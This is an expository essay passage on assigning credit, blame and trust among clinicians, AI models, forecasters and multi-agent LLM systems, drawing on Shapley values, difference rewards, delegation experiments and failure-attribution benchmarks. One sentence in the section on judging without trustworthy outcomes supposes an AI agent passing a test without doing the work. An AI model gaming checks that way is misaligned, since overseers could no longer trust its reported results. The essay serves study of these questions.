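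Opportunity is external to the party, while ability and willingness are internal. Suppose two readers of hospital scans are always willing, and an unusable image always causes an error. The first reads 90% of usable images correctly, and 80% of the images it receives are usable. The second reads 80% of usable images correctly, and 90% of the images it receives are usable. Both are right on 72% of scans, but if the hospital repairs its scanners so that every image is usable, the first will rise to 90% and the second only to 80%. While the scanners remain as they are, the controller can treat the two as equal.

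The formula assumes that the three factors are independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves note that an able party can notice bad conditions and work around them, so the assumption often fails. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that relying on a party can make it more or less trustworthy.

People who interpret outcomes can also explain away every failure. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a tendency to credit good outcomes to personal qualities and blame bad ones on the situation. In its experiment, people's trust fell more after the automation failed if the final result was also bad, and rose more after the automation succeeded if the person had failed at the task. The final result depended partly on whether the person caught the automation's mistake, which isn't evidence of how reliable the automation is. People do seem to distinguish, to some extent, between a system's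 own faults and its circumstances. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) cites a study of automated vehicles in which faults inside the system, such as failed sensors, affected trust more than roadworks or traffic did. A hospital can guard against excuses by recording the quality of each image before anyone knows whether the diagnosis was right.

### With and without each party

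Suppose that conditions are the same for everyone and that guessing would give the right diagnosis 50% of the time. The clinician alone is right 70% of the time, the model alone 80%, and the two together 84%. The pair gains 34 points over guessing, and there is more than one way to divide those points between the clinician and the model.

A party's *leave-one-out contribution* is the team's result minus the result without that party. The clinician gets 84 − 80 = 4 points and the model gets 84 − 70 = 14. That leaves 16 of the 34 points unassigned, because either party could have supplied them alone. If both would have read a scan correctly, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit for the correct diagnosis. The rule gives too much credit when two parties are useless alone but valuable together, because it credits the whole gain to each of them.

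The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides the exact total. It imagines the parties joining the team one at a time and averages what each one adds over every possible order:

- If the clinician joins first, the clinician adds 20 points (from 50 to 70) and the model adds 14.
- If the model joins first, the model adds 30 points (from 50 to 80) and the clinician adds 4.

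The clinician's average is 12 and the model's is 22. On a scan that both would have read correctly, whoever joins first raises the chance of success from a half to 1 and the second adds nothing, so on average each gets a quarter of a right answer.

Both rules need the solo figures of 70 and 80, which the hospital cannot recover from a record of joint decisions because of the identification problem. The Shapley value also needs results for every possible team. With ten parties, there are 1,024 possible teams, including the empty one. Leave-one-out needs results only for the full team and the ten teams that lack one member.

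A credit of 12 or 4 does not show that the clinician alone is right 70% of the time. When there are only two parties, comparing their credits does show which is better alone, because the gap in credit equals the gap in solo accuracy under both rules (10 points here). This comparison stops working with more parties. Suppose the hospital installs several copies of the same model, which always give the same answer, so extra copies add nothing.

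| Team | Leave-one-out: clinician | Each model | Shapley: clinician | Each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and one model | 4 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Clinician and two copies | 4 | 0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| Clinician and four copies | 4 | 0 | 7.2 | 6.7 |

Leave-one-out gives each copy of a model zero credit when there are two or more, because another copy can take its place. With four copies, even the Shapley value ranks the clinician above the model, although the model is 10 points more accurate when each works alone.

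The hospital would lose 4 points if the clinician stopped working with the model, so that is the figure to compare with the cost of the clinician's time. The clinician's Shapley value of 12, the average of 20 and 4, is the clinician's expected contribution if the model is out of service half the time. To decide who should read the next scan alone, the controller needs the solo accuracies of the clinician and the model, measured separately for each kind of scan.

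### Credit for single actions

Machine learning researchers usually want credit for a different purpose, which is to train several agents that share one reward. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed giving each agent what researchers now call a *difference reward*:

difference reward = team's result − team's result with this agent's action removed

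The "wonderful life utility", named after Frank Capra's film, applies leave-one-out to actions. It rewards an agent with the team's result minus the result the team would have had if the agent had never existed. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can increase its reward only by improving the team's result. The subtraction also cancels much of the effect of other agents' behaviour, which makes it easier for an agent to detect its own effect.

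Wolpert and colleagues tested this on 168 simulated agents that each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night's reward is highest with six visitors and low when the bar is empty or crowded. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. If each night's reward is divided equally among its visitors, agents on the crowded night have a reason to leave it. By the paper's formula, an agent that becomes the seventh visitor on a quiet night gets 0.31 instead of almost nothing, but the total reward for all nights falls by 0.03. The agent's difference reward for the same move is −0.03, which gives it no reason to switch.

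After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the total weekly reward was about 13 with difference rewards, about 6 when every agent received the whole team's reward, and about 3 with equal division. Agents that received the whole team's reward eventually reached the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards.

In the bar, simple arithmetic gives the result without one agent. In a hospital, someone has to decide what would have replaced the clinician's action. If the alternative is the model working alone, the clinician's credit is 4 points, as before. If the alternative is an average colleague who would be right 83% of the time with the model, the credit is 1 point.

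Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid choosing a replacement. They train a *critic*, a program that predicts the team's reward from the situation and everyone's actions. An agent's credit is then

credit = predicted reward for the action it took − average predicted reward over all the actions it might have taken

The average weights each action by how often the agent takes it in that situation, and it holds the other agents' actions fixed. Researchers call it a *counterfactual baseline*. Suppose the model has marked a scan as suspicious, and the critic predicts a reward of 0.9 if the clinician orders a biopsy and 0.5 otherwise. If the clinician orders one in 75% of such cases, the baseline is 0.8. Ordering the biopsy earns a credit of +0.1, and not ordering it earns −0.3.

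These credits average zero when weighted by how often the clinician takes each action, as they always do under this rule. A clinician who always orders the biopsy has a baseline of 0.9 and gets no credit. The method therefore helps an agent learn which of its own actions to take more often, but a controller can't use it to tell which of two parties is better.

It does work for training. Foerster and colleagues trained each unit in small battles of the video game StarCraft as a separate agent. They compared their method with a version that replaced the counterfactual baseline with a single estimate of how good the overall situation was. Units trained with the counterfactual baseline won more often in all four scenarios (87% against 83%, 81% against 71%, 82% against 76%, and 47% against 39%), though the smallest gap could be chance.

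The critic has to predict the results of actions the agent did not take. Agents in a game can try almost anything, so the critic's training data includes examples of most actions. A hospital's records may contain few or no cases in which a clinician ignored a suspicious scan, so the critic's prediction for that action would be largely a guess.

### Credit as a guide to future forecasts

Credit may be more useful to a controller that combines several parties' judgments than to one that picks a single judgment. Budescu and Chen (2014) tested this with forecasts in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*. They scored the crowd's average forecast from 0 to 100, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 75. A forecaster's contribution is the crowd's score with that person minus its score without them, averaged over the questions the person answered. For a new question,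 the method drops forecasters with negative contributions and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

Their first data set came from a website where volunteers forecast 104 current events. The researchers used the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions, and predicted each event with weights calculated from the other events.

| How the forecasts were combined | Mean score |
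|---|---|
| Equal weights, all 420 people | 83.7 |
| Equal weights, about 220 positive contributors | 86.5 |
| Weights by contribution, the same 220 | 88.3 |
| Weights by past accuracy, all 420 | 77.4 |
| Weights by past accuracy, best 220 | 80.1 |

Surprisingly, weighting people by their accuracy did worse than ignoring it. One likely reason is that the volunteers chose which events to forecast, so people who picked easy ones got good scores, as in Simpson's reversal. The contribution measure compares each person with others on the same events, which corrects for difficulty. Some of its advantage may come from that correction, so accuracy adjusted for difficulty would have been a fairer comparison.

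Budescu and Chen then forecast 90 later events, using weights based only on events that had already been resolved. The weighted forecasts had a mean score of 87.9, compared with 83.6 for equal weights, and were better on 71 of the 90 events. On the 16 economic events, however, the weighted forecasts did worse, scoring 78.6 compared with 83.7 for equal weights.

The second data set was the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Contribution weights raised the score for inflation from 57.9 to 61.0. For economic growth, they raised it only from 53.4 to 54.5, which is still below the 57.2 one would get by treating all seven ranges as equally likely. The forecasters evidently knew too little about growth for any weighting to help much.

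Of the 76 people who forecast inflation at least ten times, 15 scored below that 57.2 on average but still improved the crowd's forecast. This can happen when a person's errors go in the opposite direction from everyone else's. If nine people predict inflation of 1%, a tenth predicts 4%, and the true figure is 2%, the tenth has the largest error but moves the average from 1% to 1.3%. Such a person is worth including in an average but would be a poor choice to forecast alone.

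Budescu and Chen accept this limit and write that they know of no better way to choose a single expert than past accuracy. In the inflation data, an equally weighted average of the six best contributors did best, but an average of fewer than three did worse than the average of everyone.

*Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up using a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, found that the method still worked well with fewer forecasters, shorter records and some simulated malicious forecasters. A hospital has far fewer parties than a tournament, so one clinician's contribution would depend heavily on which colleagues and models were there.

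### Credit and blame

After a serious error, a hospital also has to decide who should answer for it, which is a separate task from learning whom to rely on. To learn, the controller needs an accurate account of what caused the result and what would have happened under another assignment. The hospital uses praise and blame to influence what people do next, and a good rule for one purpose can be a bad rule for the other.

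For example, if the hospital praises people for exceeding expectations, a clinician whom everyone expects to be excellent gets no praise when she is. If it pays people by their leave-one-out contribution, the only clinician who can read a rare kind of scan has a reason not to teach anyone else. Both problems come from attaching rewards to the measurements, which may themselves be accurate. It therefore makes sense to work out the causes first, and to add praise or blame only when there is a decision to make about incentives.

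The two purposes can't be fully separated, because assignments are also incentives. A clinician who expects to lose interesting work after a mistake has a reason to hide one, even if nobody mentions blame.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Qi, Schölkopf and Jin base responsibility on a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each part of a system depends on the other parts and on chance. To find out what another policy would have done in a particular case, they keep the chance factors as they were, change how the system makes the decision, and recalculate the outcome. In the system they study, an AI decides when it is confident and flags the rest of the cases for a human. The blame for adopting this policy is how much it raises the chance of error compared with leaving every case to the human. They set the blame to zero if errors become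 less likely, and reduce it if the policy saves money.

A single error is called *inevitable* if the human deciding alone would have made it too, and *avoidable* if not. This distinction was tried on chest X-rays, with a stronger image model standing in for the human.

| Kind of error | Who is responsible | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The human | 2 |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag it | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
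| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

The AI and the designers of the flagging get the blame for 156 of the 158 errors, although the stand-in for the human would have made 83 of those too. Qi and colleagues defend this by arguing that an AI should always consider whether asking for help could reduce the risk, so it is responsible for not asking even if the human would also have been wrong.

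That may be a reasonable standard of conduct, but a controller that learned from these counts would underrate the AI. Only the 73 avoidable errors show the AI doing worse than the stand-in, and even those don't measure the difference between the two, because the table leaves out any X-rays that the AI read correctly and the stand-in would have misread. The stand-in alone was still better overall, scoring 0.896 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.831 for the system. The researchers could run the stand-in on every X-ray, but a hospital would need a clinician to read every scan to sort errors this way.

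Qi and colleagues also criticize earlier methods that divide blame by Shapley value, because a party that contributes more to a task can get more of the blame. Suppose a clinician reads 900 scans and makes 90 errors, and a model reads 100 similar scans and makes 20. Dividing the 110 errors by Shapley value assigns 90 to the clinician, who is the more accurate reader. But this result comes from the hospital's choice to divide total errors. If a competent reader would get 12% of these scans wrong, the clinician made 18 fewer errors than the standard allows and the model made 8 more. Dividing the excess errors instead would put the blame on the model. Qi and colleagues' other objection, that blame should depend on what a party ought to have known or considered, is harder to answer, because a calculation based only on actual results leaves this out.

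People may also favour machines when they assign blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which one agent told another to hack bank accounts for profit. Participants blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. In another condition, the average blame ratings were about 94 for the human and 25 for the AI. People may judge a misread scan differently because it is an honest mistake. But if hospital staff also tend to blame humans more than AI, incident reports that assign fault will make the model look more reliable than it is.

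## Delayed outcomes and chains of decisions

When a hospital checks scans for cancer, a biopsy can expose a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear. Suppose that on 1,000 similar scans the clinician raises 30 false alarms and misses 10 cancers, while a new model raises 10 and misses 30. Both make 40 errors, but after two months the record shows 30 for the clinician and 10 for the model. A controller that counts every scan without a known error as a success will move work to the model only because its errors take longer to appear. It should compare the two on scans old enough for both kinds of error to have appeared, although it will then learn more slowly.

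Delay does more harm when other decisions come between a choice and its result. Suppose a car trip has ten points at which a controller chooses a driver, and the trip succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of them. At each point, the better driver is safe 99% of the time and the worse one 90%. If the controller could observe what happened at each point, it would need about 100 trials of each driver to detect the difference there. Now suppose it learns only whether the whole trip succeeded, and picks drivers at random at nine of the points. Choosing the better driver rather than the worse one at the remaining point raises the trip's chance of success from 54% to 59.5%, and the controller needs about 1,300 trips with each driver to detect that. Even a learner with a perfect memory would have this difficulty, and people make further mistakes when feedback comes late.

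### How value learning spreads a result over the steps

The simplest method credits the final result to every choice made on the trip and averages over many trips. The controller needs only 20 averages, one for each driver at each point, rather than one for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of drivers. Each trip updates one average at every point. But each average also includes the effects of luck at the other nine points.

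Q-learning reduces that noise by updating each choice from the value of the situation that follows it:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation)

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a trip has only two choices, one on the approach road and one at the junction, and a safe arrival gives a reward of 1. All values start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and the same choices lead to a safe arrival on each of the first three trips.

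| After trip | Value of the choice on the approach | Value of the choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first trip changes only the value at the junction, and the second passes part of that value back to the approach. If a trip had 165 choices, the first choice's value would not change until the 165th trip. Learning programs therefore usually replay stored trips many times, or carry the final result back several steps at once.

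Suppose that, over hundreds of trips, cars reaching the junction slowly got through 95% of the time. The controller can then credit the approach with 0.95 as soon as a car arrives slowly, and a later crash at the junction hardly counts against the approach. This works only if the controller's description of the situation includes everything that affects what happens next. If it omits speed, the controller can't distinguish a car that arrives too fast from any other, and the crash counts against whoever drives at the junction. Crediting the final result directly to the approach would eventually identify the driver who approaches too fast, but the estimates would be noisier.

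### The driving experiment

In their 2023 driving experiment, Fuchs and colleagues used a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the values. A simulated car had to cross a T-junction or a four-way junction on a flat map, among other cars that did not try to avoid it. The car followed a fixed route, so drivers controlled only its speed. The "human" and the automated driver obeyed the same driving rules and differed only in what they could detect. Blocked areas could hide other cars from either driver, fog or darkness could shorten the human's view, and the automated driver could fail to recognize cars of a certain color.

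At each step, about a tenth of a second, the network received an image of the scene as the human would perceive it, another as the automated driver would, and figures such as the distance to the goal. The controller then chose the driver with the higher estimated value. The only reward came at the end of the trip:

- if the car reached its goal, 100 − steps − reversals;
- otherwise, −100 − steps − reversals.

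A reversal is a switch that the controller undoes at the next step, such as going from human to automated and back to human. Even a good trip scored below zero, because it took about 120 steps at the four-way junction and 165 at the T-junction. A crash typically scored about −184.

The researchers tested every pairing of sound and failing drivers. These are the averages per trip at the T-junction in two of the seven conditions:

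| Sound drivers | Blocked views: reversals | Blocked views: reward | Fog and color failure: reversals | Fog and color failure: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 | −67.1 | 16.5 | −93.4 |
| Human only | 0 | −67.0 | 8.6 | −77.8 |
| Automated only | 2.0 | −69.0 | 11.9 | −93.6 |
| Neither | 1.0 | −184.0 | 1.9 | −162.4 |

The trained controller had no avoidable collisions in any condition at either junction. A collision was avoidable if choosing a sound driver would have prevented it. A controller that picked a driver at random every 10 to 40 steps had up to 26 avoidable collisions in a single setting. Fuchs and colleagues don't report the number of trips, but the average rewards at the four-way junction imply about 50 per setting. On that estimate, 26 collisions means a crash on about half the trips, as we would expect from choosing at random between a sound driver and a failing one.

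So the controller learned, from one number at the end of each trip, which views go with safe driving. The experiment is weaker evidence for changing drivers during a trip, because whenever one driver was sound, that driver could complete the whole trip alone. A rule that picked the driver with the clearer view at the start and never switched would also have prevented every avoidable collision, without any reversals.

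In some conditions the controller switched far more than it needed to. With fog and color failure at the T-junction, it made about one reversal a second even when both drivers were sound. Its average reward there was lower than the random controller's at every interval tested (from −68.9 to −92.7). Yet with both drivers sound in the same condition at the four-way junction, it made no reversals. The reward partly explains the frequent reversals, because each one subtracts only 1 point, the same as arriving a tenth of a second later. In a real car, a reversal would be alarming and perhaps dangerous. A larger penalty might have helped, but choosing one requires some of the driving knowledge that the researchers wanted to do without.

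The simulation also left out much of what makes human drivers hard to judge. The simulated human was always alert, took over instantly and failed only in ways the researchers had built in. The controller's images also showed the fog or blocked area that caused the failure, whereas a real car has no record of what its driver notices. When the researchers made the images show the wrong fog thickness or darkness, the controller still had no avoidable collisions, so a rough estimate of the driver's view may be enough. They did not test a controller without such an estimate.

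### Fewer decisions or more feedback

*Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, changed both the feedback and the number of decisions. It used a grid maze in which different agents moved one, two or three cells per turn and made errors at different rates. The controller could observe where the team was and what followed, but not the agents' actions. It received a reward every turn: 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary move, −10 for hitting a wall and −100 for running out of time, minus a penalty for the agent it had used. The controller generally did better than choosing agents at random. Rewarding every turn shortens the delay, but somebody has to decide how bad hitting a wall is compared with an extra move.

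*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) studies driving again, but with fewer choices. The controller picks a driver at the start and chooses again only when the car breaks a safety limit, such as driving too fast or too close to another car. At the end of the trip, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, minus a penalty that grows with the number and seriousness of the broken limits. Every choice gets this same reward, and because there are only a few per trip, each accounts for more of the result. In some cases, the team's performance reached about 187% of the best single driver's.

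However, the controller can't act until something has already gone wrong. The simulated cars had a top speed of 9.5 meters per second and braked at 1.8 meters per second squared, so they needed about 25 meters to stop from full speed. The drivers' minimum safe distance was 10 meters, and the controller's limits were similar. At full speed, an intervention triggered by distance alone could therefore come too late for the car to stop.

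Fuchs and colleagues contrast their method with the two-layer decision process of Balazadeh and colleagues. At every step, a controller in the upper layer picks an agent, and that agent picks an action in the lower layer. The model includes costs for using each agent, for the actions and for every switch. Because of the switching cost, the best choice depends on who already has control. Suppose the rest of the trip would cost 4 with the human and 5 with the automated driver, and a switch costs 2. The controller should then leave control with whoever has it. The 2023 driving reward penalized only immediate reversals, so a controller under that reward could switch every two steps without penalty.

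### Finding the decisive error in a team of agents

Teams of language models raise the same problem with more parties. One agent may plan, another search the web and a third write the answer, and a run can last more than 100 steps. If the answer is wrong, the designers want to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. Researchers call the task of finding this out *failure attribution*.

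Most of them look for the *decisive error*. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest step in a failed run that, if corrected, would let the run succeed when the later steps are played out again from there. The agent that took that step is held responsible for the failure. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a web-searching agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The decisive error is the comparison at step 16, which makes the count at step 19 wrong.

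Value learning suggests a different way to find the step that caused a failure. If the estimated chance of success goes from 80% to 75%, then to 30%, then to 25%, the second step seems to be the cause. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) applies this idea by choosing the step where the accumulated reward drops most. That step may not be the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run, so the two methods can disagree.

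*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this line of work with Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 systems, each labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. The best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Accuracy has since improved a good deal. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to find the error. Liao and colleagues first traced how information passed between steps, then had a model judge which repair would have made the run succeed. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also has a model reason over a graph of influences. The table separates the 126 short runs in Who&When, which average about nine steps,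 from the 58 longer ones.

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Influence graphs, with Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

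These figures are too uncertain to rank the methods. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested on only 63 short and 28 long runs, so their step accuracies have standard errors of about 6 and 9 points. Published scores also differ for the same method. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.0% step accuracy for its method on short runs, while Liao and colleagues list 45.6%.

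The labeled step is also easier to guess in short runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a guess based on position alone can find the labeled step, and recommends reporting the gain over such a guess. Even correcting only for random guessing shrinks the difference between short and long runs. Opus 5 covers 39% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on short runs, and 33% on long ones.

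Position may also explain part of a result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier to find the decisive step from the internal activity of small language models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier succeeded on 47.6% of short runs, while the model itself was right at most 14.3% of the time when asked. They conclude that models' internal activity contains more information about the decisive step than their answers do. But only the classifier had learned from labeled runs, so it may have picked up where in a run the labeled steps usually fall.

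Fuller logs also make it easier to identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents logs of 220 failed runs that include everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. With these logs, the paper's standard method correctly identified the agent in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. A controller that stores only the agents' answers therefore loses much of the evidence about which agent caused a failure.

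Another collection of failed runs, Who&When Pro, may be too easy. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the collection's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the collection that reveal the answer. The audit also examined a benchmark that mixes planted errors with natural ones. A classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on this benchmark only because its advantage on the planted errors offset its worse results on the natural ones. The natural errors are the better guide for a controller that has to judge agents at work.

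### When several corrections would have worked

The definition of a decisive error is clearest when only one correction could have saved the run. Suppose instead that a research agent invents a fact in 20 of 100 runs, and a checking agent that should catch these inventions misses half of them. Ten runs fail. Correcting either agent would have saved each of these runs, so under the rule of the earliest correction, the decisive error is always the research agent's.

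Chen and colleagues instead blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent.

| | Researcher | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mistakes | 20 in 100 runs | 10 of 20 inventions missed |
| Failures blamed on it, earliest correction | 10 | 0 |
| Failures blamed on it, point of no return | 0 | 10 |

Halving either agent's error rate would prevent five failures, so both are worth improving, but each rule makes one of them look faultless. Neither rule counts the ten inventions that the checker caught, because those runs succeeded.

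In other runs, no single correction is enough. If two agents each supply one figure for a report and both figures are wrong, correcting either one alone leaves the report wrong, so no step qualifies. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a graded score for the report, because if the report can only be right or wrong, neither correction alone reduces the failure.

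The definition also depends on which corrections are allowed. If any correction were allowed, writing the right answer at step 1 would make every run succeed, and the first agent would always be blamed. Liao and colleagues allow only a minimal repair, but someone has to judge what is minimal, just as someone had to choose the replacement action for a difference reward.

Chance complicates this further, because a team of language models may act differently each time it runs. Suppose a corrected run succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, and the original, restarted from the same step without the correction, succeeds in 5 of 10. The correction made little difference, but a single lucky attempt could make it look decisive. A fair test would repeat both versions many times. Liao and colleagues instead ask a language model to judge what would have happened, as experts did when they labeled Who&When. Chen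 and colleagues restarted runs from suspect steps, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Experts also disagree about what an agent should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled every step of 289 failed runs, and they differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the team to search the web first while another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues give the example of a planner and a web searcher that together lose track of a requirement that a place be within five minutes' walk, and either could be at fault. Language models disagree too. In *ReCast* (2026), three models looked for the root cause of 1,496 failed runs, and all three agreed on only 766.

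In and colleagues conclude that models only seem bad at failure attribution because benchmarks accept a single answer. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers matched the experts' differing explanations well. Part of that improvement is automatic, since a model succeeds more often when it has several attempts and several answers are accepted. But their main point seems right. When experts disagree this much, a score of 50% against one expert's label may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

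### From one culprit to a track record

If a method correctly identifies the step that caused a failure, a designer can repair that step. A controller, however, has to decide whether to give the agent less work in future, and one failure is usually weak evidence for that decision.

In a hypothetical team of two agents, a run fails if either agent errs. The second agent is known to err in 4% of runs. The first is equally likely to be strong (erring in 2% of runs) or weak (6%), and the two never err in the same run. After a run fails, a method that identifies the agent at fault correctly two thirds of the time selects the first agent.

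1. Failure is more likely if the first agent is weak (10% against 6%), so the failure alone raises the odds of weakness from even to 1.67 to 1.
2. Given a failure, the method would blame the first agent 53% of the time if that agent is weak and 44% if it is strong. This multiplies the odds by only 1.2.
3. The odds are now 2 to 1, so the first agent is weak with a probability of 67%. Perfect attribution would have made it 75%.

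In this case, the failure itself is stronger evidence of weakness than the verdict on which agent caused it. Each successful run also counts, multiplying the odds that the agent is weak by 90/94, so 16 successes would cancel this failure and its verdict. If a controller updates only on failed runs, its estimate of every agent's competence will fall the longer the team works.

The controller also has to divide each agent's failures by the number of steps that agent takes, because a planner that takes many steps can cause more failures than the other agents and still be more reliable per step. Attribution errors can also be biased against one role. If a method tends to attribute failures to whichever agent gave the instruction, more runs will make the controller more confident that planners are unreliable, whether or not they are.

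Wang, Wu and colleagues describe an alternative called FAMAS, which runs the same task repeatedly and looks for statistical links between steps and failure. They object that it uses a lot of resources and finds correlations without explaining them. That is a serious weakness when repairing a single run, but repeated runs are closer to what a controller needs to decide whom to rely on, because they include successes as well as failures. Chen and colleagues recorded 380 runs for their benchmark and kept only the 220 that failed. A controller would also need the 160 that succeeded.

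## Judging reliability without a trustworthy outcome

For most scans, the hospital eventually learns what the patient had, though the answer may come late or depend on a biopsy that some patients never get. The controller must also choose whom to rely on when there is no trustworthy outcome to check against. For example, two psychiatrists may disagree about a diagnosis that no laboratory test can settle, or an AI agent may find a way to pass a test without doing the work.

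### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two specialists contradict each other and knows too little about the subject to judge who is right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could still justify trusting one of them more: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate them (including through formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

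Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. The novice can notice when one specialist rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none in return. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since coaching can produce them, and language models write smoothly whether or not they are right.

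Interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs likely to do well. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to detect, because there is no unbiased specialist to compare with.

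Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge a specialist's answer when it is given can sometimes judge it later, because a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. Only someone with special knowledge can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about engines can tell that a car runs again after a repair. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible repairs to choose from.

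An expert's good record also gives the novice some reason to trust the people that expert trained or recommends. But Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally obtain records. A juror, for example, cannot look up those of the expert witnesses. Records also cover only the questions that became easy to answer. A psychiatrist may be excellent at predicting which patients will return to hospital, which anyone can check, but poor at diagnosing the underlying illness.

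That leaves agreement among experts, and Goldman treats ratings and qualifications as a form of it. He shows with Bayes' rule that greater numbers do not always add evidence. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time on both ill and healthy patients calls a patient ill. That multiplies the odds of illness by 9. If a second model then says "ill" too, the odds are multiplied again by

P(second says "ill" | first says "ill", patient ill) / P(second says "ill" | first says "ill", patient healthy)

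If the second model is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, this ratio is also 9, and the two reports together raise the chance of illness from 50% to 98.8%. If it repeats the first model's answer 80% of the time whatever the truth, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the chance of illness stays at the 90% it reached after the first report. Goldman's own example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence to the guru's opinion, so a few independent experts can outweigh a larger group that copies one person.

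### Inferring accuracy from agreement

When errors are independent, agreement can also show how accurate each party is, even if nobody ever learns the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this with patient records in mind.

The simplest case has yes-or-no questions and readers who are equally accurate whichever answer is right. For each reader, let e = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that e is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong. With accuracies a₁ and a₂, this gives

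agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂

Suppose three readers, A, B and C, have read the same scans.

| Pair | Agreement | Product of their e values |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third cancels B and C and leaves the square of A's e: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So A's e is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. Three readers who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other just as often as A, B and C do, so the controller also has to assume that all three beat chance.

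Dawid and Skene's full method handles questions with more than two answers and lets a reader be better at some answers than at others. It alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that implements it, sets out:

1. Using the current estimates of each reader's error rates, calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every case.
2. Using those probabilities as if they were partial outcomes, estimate the error rates again.

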